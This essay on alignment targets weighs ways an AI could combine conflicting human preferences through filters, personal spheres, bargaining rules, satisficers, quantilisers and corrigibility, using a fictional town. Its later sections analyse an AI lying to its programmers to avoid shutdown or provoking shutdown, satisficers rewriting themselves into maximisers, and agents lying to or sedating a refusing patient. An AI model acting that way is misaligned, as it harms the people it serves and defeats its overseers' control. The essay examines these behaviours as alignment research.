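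Any AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, but any AI that gives him real influence over what it wants for him will leave him alone. Cederborg therefore concluded that no AI can both meet his requirement and do what a group wants. He thought people overlook this because they imagine the group as a kind of person, who would surely object if the AI mistreated one of its members. But there are many ways to combine billions of people's wishes, and until the designers choose one, there is no such person to object.

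The example leaves out people's views about autonomy to make the logic clear. In a real town, most people would probably object to an AI rewriting a man's mind over his knuckles, so an AI that followed the group would often leave him alone too. But his safety would depend on their opinion, and Cederborg wants him to be safe even if their opinion changes.

Cederborg suggested a version of the rule in which the AI would count a preference about Steve only if it expressed concern for his well-being or if he would approve of the AI counting it. This version excludes Dov's wish about Ana but keeps the kindness of Eve's friends, which Dworkin's filter would exclude. It would still count Ben's daughter's wish that the AI would mend his hip whatever he says, because her wish is sincere concern for his well-being. To protect Ben, the rule would have to count only preferences that he approved of.

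A right over the AI's preferences, unlike a right over outcomes, does not have to cover everything a person cares about. If two people want the AI to treat the same historical monument in opposite ways, it can't please both, but neither has to fear that it wants to hurt them. Cederborg considers his requirement necessary for safety but far from sufficient. He admits that it will often be unclear whether a design meets it, and he mainly wants to use it to reject designs that clearly don't.

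### Smoke, offers and closed clinics

A person's skin is an easy boundary to draw, but most of what people want to protect lies outside it. Deeds and planning laws determine where Critch's fence stands, and an AI can't tell from physics alone whether those laws are fair. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, the user tailcalled gave the example of a block of flats that shades the house next door. If that counts as a violation, one householder can stop hundreds of people from having homes.

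Smoke causes the same difficulty. If no smoke may cross the fence, nobody can light a fire, but if a little may cross, someone has to decide how much. The obvious way is to compare what the neighbour suffers with what the fire is worth. We would then be deciding how large the sphere is by weighing one person's gain against another's, which the sphere was supposed to prevent. This problem matters less for Ben's hip than for his bonfire. His refusal does affect his daughter, who drives him to the shops, but hardly anyone would say this gives her the right to have him operated on.

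Offers of help are easier to handle, up to a point. Ben could put a sign on his gate telling the AI not to call, and an AI that respected his sphere would obey it. He would then miss news of a treatment he might have accepted, but that would be his choice. However, the sign would not stop the local clinic from closing once everyone else went to the AI, even though the AI would never have come near him. Keeping the clinic open for him would mean either interfering with the doctor's decision to retire or stopping the other residents from choosing where to get care.

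A sphere also gives no protection against neglect. An AI could run the farms and power stations for fifty years, until nobody else knew how, and then stop. People would starve, even though the AI had never entered anyone's sphere.

Tailcalled also worried that if an AI's goal were to prevent violations, people would learn to describe whatever they wanted as a violation to get its help. This is a good objection to a utilitarianism of rights. An AI that merely stayed out of people's spheres, without policing everyone else, would give them less reason to complain, but someone else would then have to stop burglars.

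### Children, and a door that opens one way

Children are the hardest case for any theory of spheres. Parents make children eat vegetables, go to school and get vaccinated without their agreement. As tailcalled noted, it is hard to distinguish these from abuse by asking whether someone has crossed a boundary. Most people instead ask whether the child comes to harm, and they often disagree about the answer.

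Yudkowsky used infants to argue against giving every individual a separate say from the start. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult, even though its genes would make it one and its parents want it to grow up. An AI that extrapolated the baby's volition and followed it might produce a superintelligent infant that never became anything we would recognise as human. People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might likewise lack the understanding to want what everyone else would call rescue. Yudkowsky did not claim to know that following such people's volitions would be wrong, and thought a later civilisation might say we should let them go their own way. But he did not want the programmers to settle the question by accident. A collective procedure could produce a rule, for instance, that every six-year-old must grow to eighteen before choosing what to become next.

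Yudkowsky's main argument was that we can go from a collective procedure to an individual one, but not back. Once everyone had their own sphere, no one person's volition could redraw the lines between them, so a mistake by the programmers would be permanent. The programmers would also have to decide immediately who counts as an individual, including whether chimpanzees do. He added that people have always affected one another without consent, and that having to pay some attention to the rest of humanity might be good.

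This argument is strong against building in a complete set of spheres, with rules about land, smoke and parenthood, but weaker against building in one narrow rule, such as that a competent adult may refuse changes to their own body and mind. A collective procedure can also do things that nobody can undo. If humanity's combined volition changed Ben into someone who welcomed its help and later decided that everyone should have a sphere, that decision would come too late to protect the Ben who had refused. The programmers could also build in rules that a very large majority could amend. Ben would then be less secure than with a permanent right, but more secure than if he had to wait for the majority to grant him one.

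### A private world for everyone

If the problem is that people share a space, they could each live in a separate one. Yampolskiy (2019) proposed in *Personal Universes* that a superintelligent AI give each person a simulated world that adapts to that person's values alone, so nobody would have to combine different people's preferences. A person could be a king, an adventurer or a villain, and could undo a decision they regretted. The other inhabitants would be convincing characters without inner experience. People could visit each other's worlds, or share one if they agreed on its rules, as long as each was free to leave. If the AI running one world failed, it would harm only that world.

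Yampolskiy claimed that this arrangement is better for everyone except those who want others to have less of what they value. It could work well for people whose wishes concern only their own experience. The two violinists could each lead an orchestra, and the man who wants a blue town hall could have one. With enough computing power, even Max would have less reason to take anyone else's share.

But many people want more than the right experiences. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick described a machine that could give you any experience you wanted while you floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse it because they want to actually do things and be in touch with something real. Yampolskiy recognised that living in a "fake" world might trouble people, even if they couldn't tell it from the real one, and thought it would probably be desirable to make them forget where they were.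 That would spare them the distress but not give them what they wanted. For example, a mother who wants her son to be happy would not get her wish if she were given a cheerful copy of him who feels nothing.

A simulated world suits Ben worse than the town did. In one version of the proposal, people keep their biological bodies, and robots look after them while they are in the simulation. Ben would spend his days in a world the AI had built, believing that he managed without help, while a machine turned him over and took care of his hip. For Cleo, the AI could create a town where nobody had ever invented such a thing. She would live there contentedly, but it is the only kind of place where the AI could fully overrule her objection without her noticing.

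They might do better to stay in the physical world. Yampolskiy thought it would be easier to secure once most people had left, and Ben could keep his house there if the AI left him the means to live in it. Cleo could stay too, although the AI running the other worlds would also look after the physical one.

If Dov only enjoys watching someone who looks like Ana suffer, a character without feelings would satisfy him, and Ana would be safe. If he wants the real Ana to suffer, his private world can't satisfy him, and he may try to break into hers. Yampolskiy listed sabotage by such people among the weaknesses of his proposal. If Dov wants a victim who can feel, the AI would have to refuse him, and to enforce that rule it would have to look inside everyone's world. An abolitionist could not be content with a private paradise unless she was sure that somebody was checking the other worlds for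 suffering.

In *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Roko (2024) proposed a similar plan for separate utopias, in which an AI advocate represents each person. Its rules forbid torturing any mind the advocates create, and each new mind must enthusiastically consent to existing. Cederborg replied with the case of Bob, who bears no grudge against anyone but believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics such as Steve. Bob's advocate could design a version of Steve who consents because he feels a duty to exist, but who is then tormented only by his own thoughts. One answer is that this would work only if Bob's advocate were much cleverer than the AIs enforcing the rules. If it did work, what was happening in Bob's world would horrify the original Steve, even though his own world was exactly as he had asked.

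## The view that conflicts should be settled by bargaining

Separate worlds work badly for people who care what happens in each other's worlds. Couples, neighbours and countries often have wishes about each other's affairs, and they usually negotiate when those wishes conflict. An AI could negotiate on everyone's behalf by working out what the residents would agree to if each had a skilled and loyal representative, and then carrying out the agreement.

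Dov's hatred, Cleo's objection and Ana's wish for help would all count in the bargaining, and each resident would get as much as their representative could win. Nobody would have to write a filter or draw a boundary beforehand. Residents could also trade, because they care most about different things. Suppose Ben's neighbours would slightly prefer him to have his hip mended, but he strongly objects. His representative could give up his say over the bus routes and the colour of the town hall in return for a promise to leave his hip alone. This would protect Ben without a built-in right to refuse, provided he had enough to offer.

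### Dividing the gains

The result of a negotiation depends on the baseline, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that they should choose the outcome with the largest product of gains over the baseline. If *u*₁(*x*) and *u*₂(*x*) are two people's scores for outcome *x*, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their scores for the baseline, the Nash bargaining solution is the *x* that maximises

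(*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁) × (*u*₂(*x*) − *d*₂),

leaving out any outcome that puts either of them below the baseline. With more people, the product has one factor for each.

Suppose two farmers, Nora and Piet, share a pump that can run for twelve hours a day. An hour of water is worth three points to Nora and one to Piet, and without a deal the pump stays off. If Nora gets *h* hours, the product of their points is 3*h* × (12 − *h*), which is largest when *h* is 6, so they get six hours each. An AI that maximized their total points would give Nora all twelve.

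Nash proved that his rule is the only one with all four of these properties. It chooses an outcome in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. It gives the same amount to people in identical positions. The outcome does not depend on the size of the units used to measure each person's gains, and it does not change if an option the parties would not have chosen is removed.

The baseline does affect the result. Suppose Nora can sell her share of the pump for 12 points if the talks fail. The product becomes (3*h* − 12) × (12 − *h*), and she now gets eight hours. She would also get eight hours if she had no buyer but would dam Piet's stream if the talks failed, costing him four points. The product would then be 3*h* × (12 − *h* + 4). Under Nash's rule, one side can gain as much by worsening the other's fallback as by improving its own.

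### A parliament and an imaginary lottery

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a form of bargaining for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be right. The delegates negotiate and vote, and she follows their decision. As Arbital explains, delegates who care strongly about one decision can use much of their limited influence on it.

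Arbital's account of CEV applies this model to people. Each person has a delegate who represents their extrapolated wishes, and the delegates decide together what the AI will do. They must negotiate as if an option with 30 per cent of the votes had a 30 per cent chance of winning, but the AI actually carries out the option with the most votes.

The imaginary lottery is there to protect minorities. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a population in which 51 per cent agree about everything and have a mild preference for the AI to hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. Any rule that picks the option that beats every other in a one-to-one vote would let them do it. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely wanted this would give up the idea to avoid a civil war, but with a superintelligence on its side it would have nothing to fear. Under the lottery,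 the majority's delegates must act as if they have a 49 per cent chance of losing, so they have something to fear again.

### The price of not creating a hell

These rules make the baseline a lottery in which each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Cederborg noticed that this gives extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and Yudkowsky accepted the point in a note he added to Arbital's page in 2023.

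In Yudkowsky's example, 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. Let heaven be worth 1 to an ordinary person, getting nothing be worth 0, and hell be worth −100. If any ordinary dictator would create heaven for all the ordinary people, the baseline for each of them is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

For the other delegates, getting nothing is slightly better than letting the talks fail. The 1 per cent can therefore demand the entire future in exchange for not creating hell.

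If the 1 per cent were merely greedy and would leave the others with nothing as dictators, the baseline would be 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, so they could demand only about a hundredth of the future. The rest of their influence in Yudkowsky's example comes from wanting to hurt people.

More generally, if a share *p* of people want a hell that is *H* times as bad as heaven is good, an ordinary person's baseline is (1 − *p*) − *pH*. The baseline falls to zero when *p* = 1/(1 + *H*).

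| How many times as bad hell is as heaven is good | Share of people wanting hell that brings the baseline to zero | Number in a population of eight billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 11 | About 727 million |
| 100 | 1 in 101 | About 79 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,001 | About 800,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,001 | About 8,000 |

The baseline is only the worst deal that an ordinary person would accept, and a good bargaining rule could get them a better one. Take a hundred people, one of whom wants hell for the rest but would be just as happy to own everything. If the other ninety-nine each get a fraction *x* of heaven, Nash's rule maximises

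(*x* + 0.01)⁹⁹ × (0.99 − *x*).

The best *x* is 0.98, so the hostile man gets 2 per cent of the future instead of the 1 per cent he would get if he were merely greedy. Everyone else keeps the rest, but his share still grows with the harm he wants to do, and he gets the whole future if hell is 9,900 times as bad as heaven is good.

He could also demand something other than resources. In Cederborg's original case, a few fanatics believe that heretics deserve the worst punishment a superintelligence can devise. Their delegates offer to settle for a lesser punishment if the heretics' delegates vote for it. The lesser punishment could still be horrific, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In another version, some heretics are willing to convert, and their delegates vote to let the AI punish the others because that is the only way to protect the people they represent.

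### Rare, reformed or excluded

People who sincerely want a hell may be too rare to matter. If they were one in a million and hell were a hundred times as bad as heaven is good, an ordinary person's baseline would be about 0.9999, and the fanatics could demand almost nothing. One commenter suggested that minds designed for happiness might feel joy as intense as any suffering, which would make hell only as bad as heaven is good.

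This is a good reply if there is a limit to how bad a hell can be. But the fanatics' influence depends on their number multiplied by the harm they want, and a superintelligence could probably invent harms that nobody has imagined. Even a man who only mildly wants heretics to suffer has the same advantage, because the other delegates fear what he would do as dictator.

The same commenter guessed that nobody would want anyone tortured forever after thinking it through. Cederborg doubts this because the moral feelings behind the wish are common. Many people think that wrongdoers deserve punishment and that anyone who could punish them but refuses is also doing wrong, and new facts might not change their minds. The designers could look for a way of extrapolating people that makes fanatics harmless, but they would have to use it on everybody, and he thinks the side effects would be hard to foresee.

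Another possibility is to exclude the fanatics or filter out their hostile wishes before the bargaining starts. That would break the promise to count everyone's values, and people who expected to be excluded might fight over who controls the AI. Cederborg argues that it also would not solve the problem, because whoever in the remaining group most wanted to hurt others would then have the greatest advantage. A filter could also miss some hostile wishes. He imagines a man who wants heretics put in whatever situation would make the man himself feel the most regret. The wish is not defined in terms of their suffering, but fulfilling it could be terrible for them. Cederborg would rather give each person influence over the AI's goals for that person.

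Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use this lottery as a baseline. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem was not smart enough to implement CEV, and that this might include him.

### No AI as the baseline

Another rule would let the delegates vote only for Pareto improvements, which make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Dalrymple suggested this in a discussion of his post *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, and proposed comparing each option with a world without superintelligence. Nobody could then threaten to vote for hell, because hell would leave its victims worse off than they would be in that world.

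This baseline seems fair to refusers and objectors, since they are asking only for what they already have. But few options meet it, as shown by the table of residents' gains and losses compared with having no AI.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps those who accept and leaves Ben alone | +8 | 0 | −9 | −2 |
| AI helps everyone, Ben included | +8 | −7 | −10 | −2 |
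| AI leaves Ben alone and harms Ana as Dov wishes | −2 | 0 | −9 | +5 |

Cleo is worse off in every outcome with an AI, and Dov is worse off whenever the AI helps Ana. The unanimity rule therefore gives each of them a veto over helping Ana, and it treats them the same even though one hates her and the other wishes her no harm.

If they both moved away, voluntary help would be a Pareto improvement, because Ana would gain eight points and Ben would lose nothing. Under Nash's rule, though, it would score no better than having no AI, because Ben gains nothing and the product of their gains is 8 × 0 = 0. The simplest fix is to exclude from the product anyone who can't gain, as long as they don't lose. If the AI instead searched for something that Ben would accept, it would have a new reason to pester him.

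### Paying people to agree

The AI can't bargain with Cleo and Dov in the table because their scores depend only on whether it exists and how others fare. Real people usually want other things as well, so the AI could try to compensate them. A commenter on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* imagined nine heretics, one fanatic and a machine that can make twenty cakes. Each person gains a point for every cake they get, but the fanatic also loses a point for every cake a heretic gets. If they share the cakes equally, he gains two points and loses eighteen. But if he gets eleven and each heretic gets one, he gains eleven and loses nine, so everybody is better off than with no cakes.

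This is a good argument against giving up too early. A superintelligence could have an enormous amount to give away, and many people who object to it might accept an offer. Cleo might agree to let the AI run the rest of the country if it left her valley alone for good.

The cake example also shows who benefits from compensation. The fanatic gets eleven times as much as any heretic because seeing them eat upsets him. Cederborg thinks that if the rule considered only people who could be bribed, the outcome would mostly favor those who could barely be bribed.

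### The man who has no price

Cederborg answered the cake example with Bob, the man from his reply to Roko who believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics. Bob would prefer no AI to an unethical one that decides the world's future. If the AI punishes a heretic, the heretic is worse off than before, and if it doesn't, Bob is, so Bob and one heretic among eight billion people are enough to rule out every option.

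The commenter wondered why Bob would object to an AI that merely made cakes, since the heretics also go unpunished when there is no AI. Cederborg answers that Bob cares about who holds power. In Bob's view, good deeds don't offset the AI's failure to punish, just as a murderer who gives money to a hospital is still a murderer. The AI couldn't satisfy him by making a few cakes and then dismantling itself, or by building a successor that was unable to punish anyone, because he would still see an unethical AI deciding what happens to the world.

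Bob's reason for objecting is repellent, but like Cleo, he thinks a world with an AI in charge is worse than one without, whatever he gets in return. A unanimity rule that lets Cleo block the AI must also let Bob block it, because the rule applies regardless of anyone's reasons.

The commenter replied that a superintelligence could choose from a vast number of actions, so some would probably suit everybody. That is likely if people's demands are only hard to satisfy, but more options don't help if one person insists on something that another refuses. The commenter first estimated a 20 per cent chance that such people would rule out every Pareto improvement, but later agreed with Cederborg that they would if the baseline was a world with no AI.

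Cederborg explains that when economists call a new policy a Pareto improvement that would make everyone better off, they leave out people like Bob, who would hate to see heretics prosper. Nobody minds, because such people have no veto over economic policy. An AI that gave everyone a veto would have to include them, unless its makers first decided whose objections to ignore.

### Moving the baseline again

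If the rule leaves no options, the AI presumably does nothing. This doesn't please Bob either, because an unethical AI now exists. The commenter therefore proposed comparing each option with a world where the AI exists but never acts. Bob could then no longer block an option just because it involved an AI, since the baseline would have one too.

Cederborg responded by imagining a second man, who agrees with Bob about everything except how to describe an AI that never acts. This man sees such an AI as an object, so he doesn't mind it until it does something. If the inactive AI is the baseline, any action that failed to punish heretics would leave him worse off. Using this baseline would also take away Cleo's veto over the AI's existence, although she might still object to anything it did. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether she is defending what she has or asking for something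 new.

People who don't want to hurt anyone can also block each other. Cederborg imagines two followers of ancient Egyptian religion, Intef and Ahmose. Builders once used the stones of an old temple to build a newer one, which later fell down. Intef believes that anyone able to rebuild the older temple must do so, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. The AI can't use the same stones for both. Each man would rather see the stones destroyed by accident than have the AI use them for the wrong temple or leave them lying there. So each prefers the AI to do nothing, even if another AI will then destroy the stones and kill everyone.

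Even a terrible baseline might not produce agreement. Suppose the AI will make everyone feel as if they are on fire unless they all agree to a deal. Two extreme believers could still block any relief if each refused to let the AI help a heretic and every person was a heretic to at least one of them. Believers like this are surely very rare, and nobody would choose such a baseline, but when a deal needs everyone's consent, two people can be enough to prevent it.

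### Majorities and strong feelings

Majority rule removes the individual veto. If the residents' town voted between voluntary help and no AI, Ben would abstain, and Cleo and Dov would outvote Ana two to one. If two more people like Ana moved in, help would win three to two. Cleo would then lose and get nothing in return, and a solid majority could treat the minority however it liked. A higher threshold, such as two-thirds or nine-tenths, would protect smaller minorities, but it would also let smaller groups keep help from everyone else.

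A vote also ignores how strongly people feel. An AI could instead add up the scores people give to outcomes, but it would have to make those scores comparable between people. One method adjusts them so that everyone's scores have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from a person's mean score. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* shows that this method can give a single person control.

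Suppose one man scores a million options, giving 1 to his favourite and 0 to the rest. His scores have a standard deviation, the square root of the variance, of about 0.001. An ordinary person who gives 1 to half the options and 0 to the rest has a standard deviation of 0.5. To make the variances equal, the AI divides each person's scores by their standard deviation. The man's favourite is now 1,000 points ahead of everything else, while an ordinary person's good options are only 2 points ahead of the bad ones. He can outvote 499 people who think his favourite is one of the worst options. With a billion trillion options, he could outvote everyone on Earth.

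An objector may have preferences of this kind if she accepts only the world without an AI and finds all the others equally bad. The method would effectively give her a veto. But it would give the same power to a man who would accept only one particular hellish world, so it protects her only incidentally.

### Moral trade and threats

Few real negotiations need the consent of everyone alive. People with different moral views often make smaller deals, which philosophers call moral trade. For example, a man who cares most about poverty could agree to give up meat if his vegetarian neighbour gives more to the poor. Both think the world is better as a result, although they still disagree about what matters most.

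Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers whether deals like this could make the far future go well if only some people were trying to do what is right. With the resources of many stars to divide, groups with different aims might each get most of what they wanted. One group could keep the Earth wild while another filled distant planets with cities. An objector who only wanted somewhere free of AI could make such a deal, but one who wanted no AI anywhere could not.

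MacAskill and Moorhouse see threats as a serious danger to this kind of future. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, they warn that some groups might carry out their threats and bring about what others most want to avoid. They think threats might be quite hard to prevent, and that if nobody prevents them, the future could easily lose much of its value or even be worse than nothing. Trade could also fail because a few people take power, or because a majority bans what a minority values most. They compare such bans to laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which someone who valued only pleasure might see as a ban on the best things money can buy.

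A threat needs a different remedy from a hostile preference. When Nora threatens to dam Piet's stream, she doesn't want the dam, only more water. If everyone knew that the AI would never reward threats, she would have no reason to make one. The AI could set the baseline at what each person would do if they had no hope of influencing the deal, which would exclude her dam. The baseline would still include the hell that Cederborg's fanatics want to create, because they would create it even if nobody offered them anything to stop.

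### Whether it pays to exaggerate

All these rules depend on what people want, which gives them a reason to misreport it. Under Nash's rule, Nora gains nothing by exaggerating how much she likes water, because the units cancel out, but she can gain by inventing a buyer for her share of the pump. Similarly, compensation gives an objector who would be content with a hundred acres free of AI a reason to hold out for the whole county, and under a unanimity rule nobody can go ahead without her consent.

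Bostrom's parliament discourages exaggeration because each delegate has limited influence. If Ben's delegate uses most of his influence on a minor complaint, he has less left to protect Ben's hip. The limit doesn't discourage lies about what Ben would do as dictator, though, because the other delegates would make concessions to avoid something bad even if Ben's delegate used no influence on it.

An AI that could read people's real preferences, as CEV is roughly supposed to do, would detect a bluff, but it would still reward anyone who really wanted to hurt others. People who knew the rules in advance might then try to become more hateful, or raise their children to be, and their hatred would be sincere by the time the AI measured it. It is hard to say how many would do this, but a rule meant to settle conflicts should not give them a reason to try.

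Better voting rules can't remove the problem completely. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite each proved that almost every voting rule that leaves nothing to chance sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences. The only exceptions are rules under which one voter always decides or fewer than three options can ever win. If the AI actually held the lottery and let the winner decide, nobody could gain by lying, because a person's answer would matter only if their name came up. But in Yudkowsky's example, the lottery would also have a one in a hundred chance of creating hell.

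## The view that the AI should be limited, stoppable or not built

Filters, protected spheres and bargaining all change what the AI aims at, but they don't limit how far it goes in pursuing that aim. If the filter or the baseline contains a mistake, the AI will pursue that mistake as far as its abilities allow. Some people think this lack of limits is the problem, and that no better way of combining Ana's wishes with Cleo's would solve it. *De-emphasise alignment, emphasise restraint*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that successful alignment could make some dangers worse, because a single set of values might come to dominate the future. It recommends slowing AI progress and keeping AI agents' goals narrow.

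People who agree could limit how hard the AI tries, make sure that somebody can stop it, or refuse to build it.

### Good enough, by any means

A satisficer would stop once the town's total reached the threshold, so it would have no reason to press Ben for his last two points. But a threshold excludes only bad results, and the AI could still use drastic means to get good ones. If it scores each outcome by the preferences people will have afterwards, changing everyone's minds and helping only volunteers can both pass a threshold of 20, and the rule doesn't determine which the AI chooses. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, Ben's safety depends on the order in which it searches.

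A satisficer that can rewrite its own code might also turn itself into a maximiser, as Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). He imagined an agent whose goal is met once it expects to make nine paperclips. If it became a maximiser, it could expect to make at least as many paperclips as before. If its existing plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple, rewriting is the easier way to reach nine.

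One of Armstrong's readers gave an example. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she turns down the nine. Sally knows she would take the nine, because it meets her target. Before the toss, she therefore expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her target. A maximiser would turn down the nine and so expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser.

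Other readers objected that this depends on how we define the target. If every paperclip after the ninth is worth nothing to Sally, she gains nothing by holding out for ten. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser with a cap on its score. It might count its paperclips over and over to be sure it had them, though it would not turn the planet into paperclips just to have more. A satisficer could also leave its own code alone and build a maximiser to do the work, so Ben could still face a maximiser at his gate.

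### The best one in a hundred

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent she called a quantiliser, which judges its methods by how ordinary they are. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it. The agent starts with a set of possible actions, each weighted by how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks them by how well they serve its goal, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random according to the weights. If *q* is 1, the agent imitates people. The smaller *q* is, the more it resembles a maximiser.

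Taylor could prove a limit on the harm it does. Write *p*(*a*) for the probability that a person would take action *a*, and *h*(*a*) for the harm the action causes, which is never below zero. By discarding the other actions, the quantiliser becomes more likely to take those it keeps, but never by more than a factor of 1/*q*. Its expected harm is therefore at most

(1/*q*) × [*p*(*a*₁)*h*(*a*₁) + *p*(*a*₂)*h*(*a*₂) + …],

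which is 1/*q* times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. The factor is 10 when *q* is 0.1 and 100 when *q* is 0.01. The limit holds even for harms that nobody thought to mention to the AI. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who takes an apple at random will very probably get a good one, while someone who searches for the most extreme apple may find the rotten one.

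Now suppose the goal is to get Ben's hip mended, and the AI has records of 1,000 carers whose patients refused an operation. Six hundred dropped the subject, 300 asked again later, 90 had a relative bring it up, nine lied about the danger of waiting, and one sedated the patient and had the operation done anyway. Suppose also that each method is more likely than the one before to get a hip mended.

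| Agent | Drops the subject | Asks again | Uses a relative | Lies | Sedates Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (*q* = 1) | 60% | 30% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Quantiliser (*q* = 0.1) | 0% | 0% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Quantiliser (*q* = 0.01) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Maximiser | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Ben is much safer with either quantiliser than with the maximiser. But nine carers in ten either dropped the subject or just asked again, and neither quantiliser ever does either, because ranking the carers by how many hips they got mended discards the ones who took the refusal best. Carers lied or used sedation one time in a hundred, while the quantiliser with *q* at 0.01 does so every time, a full 100-fold increase in risk. A ranking that took proper account of Ben's refusal would put the considerate carers at the top, but the quantiliser was supposed to protect him when the ranking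 was wrong.

MIRI acknowledges that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. If the AI with *q* at 0.1 made 200 independent choices, each with a 1 per cent chance of sedating Ben, the chance that it would sedate him at least once would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

A satisficer might build a maximiser to meet its goal. A quantiliser would be very unlikely to do this, because it selects from the kinds of actions carers take, and hardly any carer has ever responded to a stubborn patient that way.

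Ben's extra safety would leave Ana worse off. If the cure for her back is something no doctor would think of trying, a quantiliser will probably never try it either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that limiting how hard an AI optimises would reduce its performance too much to be worthwhile. It is also unclear how to make a quantiliser. *Embedded Agency* asks where the trusted set of actions would come from, and a writer for Forethought's newsletter calls how to train one an open problem.

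*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also discusses short-sighted training, in which the AI learns from an overseer's approval of each step and gets no credit for later results. This can stop language model agents from learning tricks that take several steps, but like the myopic reward in Carroll and colleagues' comparison, it still allows manipulation that is rewarded immediately.

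### An instruction with an upper edge

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, designed an agent that has no score to push up at all. It works from an aspiration, which is a set of acceptable results. Their example is a shopping trip for ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, at no more than a euro each. If *o* is the number of oranges, *a* the number of apples and *c* the cost in euros, a result is acceptable when

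*o* + *a* = 10 and *c* ≤ 10.

An eleventh apple would be a mistake, however cheap it was.

Before each action, the agent works out which average results it can still reach. It then sets a target for each possible outcome of the action, so that the overall average stays within the original set. Usually many actions would do, and it chooses among them partly at random and partly by safety tests. One test favours actions close to what people normally do. Another favours actions that avoid situations from which the agent could throw its surroundings into disorder if it malfunctioned. Dima and colleagues proved that the agent always fulfils its aspiration if that was possible at the start. They advise against maximising scores on the safety tests too, since that could bring back the problem they were trying to avoid.

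An aspiration can also be a list of probabilities, so the town could ask for at least a 90 per cent chance that Ana gets her treatment and at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that the AI treats Ben against his will. Ben's two missing points would then give the AI no reason to act. This works well for a refuser, but only if someone includes him in the list. If the instruction mentions only Ana, and the quickest way to treat her is to turn Ben's house into a clinic, he has to rely on the general safety tests. Cleo can't get what she wants from any such list, because the AI can't both treat Ana and be absent.

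The proof also assumes that the agent has a correct model of a small, finite world. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024), which describes the project behind the paper, adds that engineers must write the decision rule by hand, because a rule that emerged from training might turn out to be a maximising one. Today's leading systems do not meet this requirement, which excludes any agent that consists of one large neural network. The project also leaves aside the possibility that the agent gets another machine to do the maximising.

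### What a shutdown should be worth

Limits on effort will sometimes fail, so people may also want to be able to stop the AI. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "corrigible" for an AI that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Such an AI tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or switch it off, and does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage, and makes sure any AI it builds is corrigible too.

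A goal-directed AI tends to resist being switched off, because it can't pursue its goal once it is off. Soares and colleagues described a hypothetical AI that maximises everyone's inner satisfaction. Its programmers aren't worried, because they expect to be able to tell it if they are dissatisfied. The AI studies whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, starts drugging everyone, and resists being switched off because that would end the drugging.

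The programmers could add a penalty for deception, but the AI would look for ways to mislead them that the definition of deception didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compared this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. They wanted an AI that had no reason to resist in the first place.

The most direct way to do this is to reward the AI for shutting down when somebody presses the button. Suppose the AI gets 10 points for its normal work and *c* points for shutting down, and there is a 50 per cent chance that its programmers will press the button. By giving up one point's worth of work, the AI can either reassure them with a lie, which cuts that chance to 10 per cent, or alarm them, which raises it to 90 per cent.

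| What the AI does | Expected score | If *c* = 5 | If *c* = 10 | If *c* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the programmers to decide | 5 + 0.5*c* | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Reassures them | 8.1 + 0.1*c* | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Alarms them | 0.9 + 0.9*c* | 5.4 | 9.9 | 14.4 |

An AI that values shutdown too little lies to stay on, while one that values it too much tries to get itself switched off. Soares and colleagues warned that the second kind might do serious harm to make sure somebody pressed the button, and they proved that both problems arise in general. Here, the AI leaves the decision to its programmers if *c* is 10, because it then expects as much from shutting down as from carrying on. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes research into making an AI indifferent in this way while also making it want to keep the button, since an AI that doesn't mind whether anybody presses the button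 has no reason to put effort into repairing it.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defended making shutdown the AI's main goal. If such an AI escaped human control, it could reach its own off button and would press it. The obvious danger is that the AI will threaten or hurt people to make them switch it off, but Goldstein argued that this is less serious than it looks.

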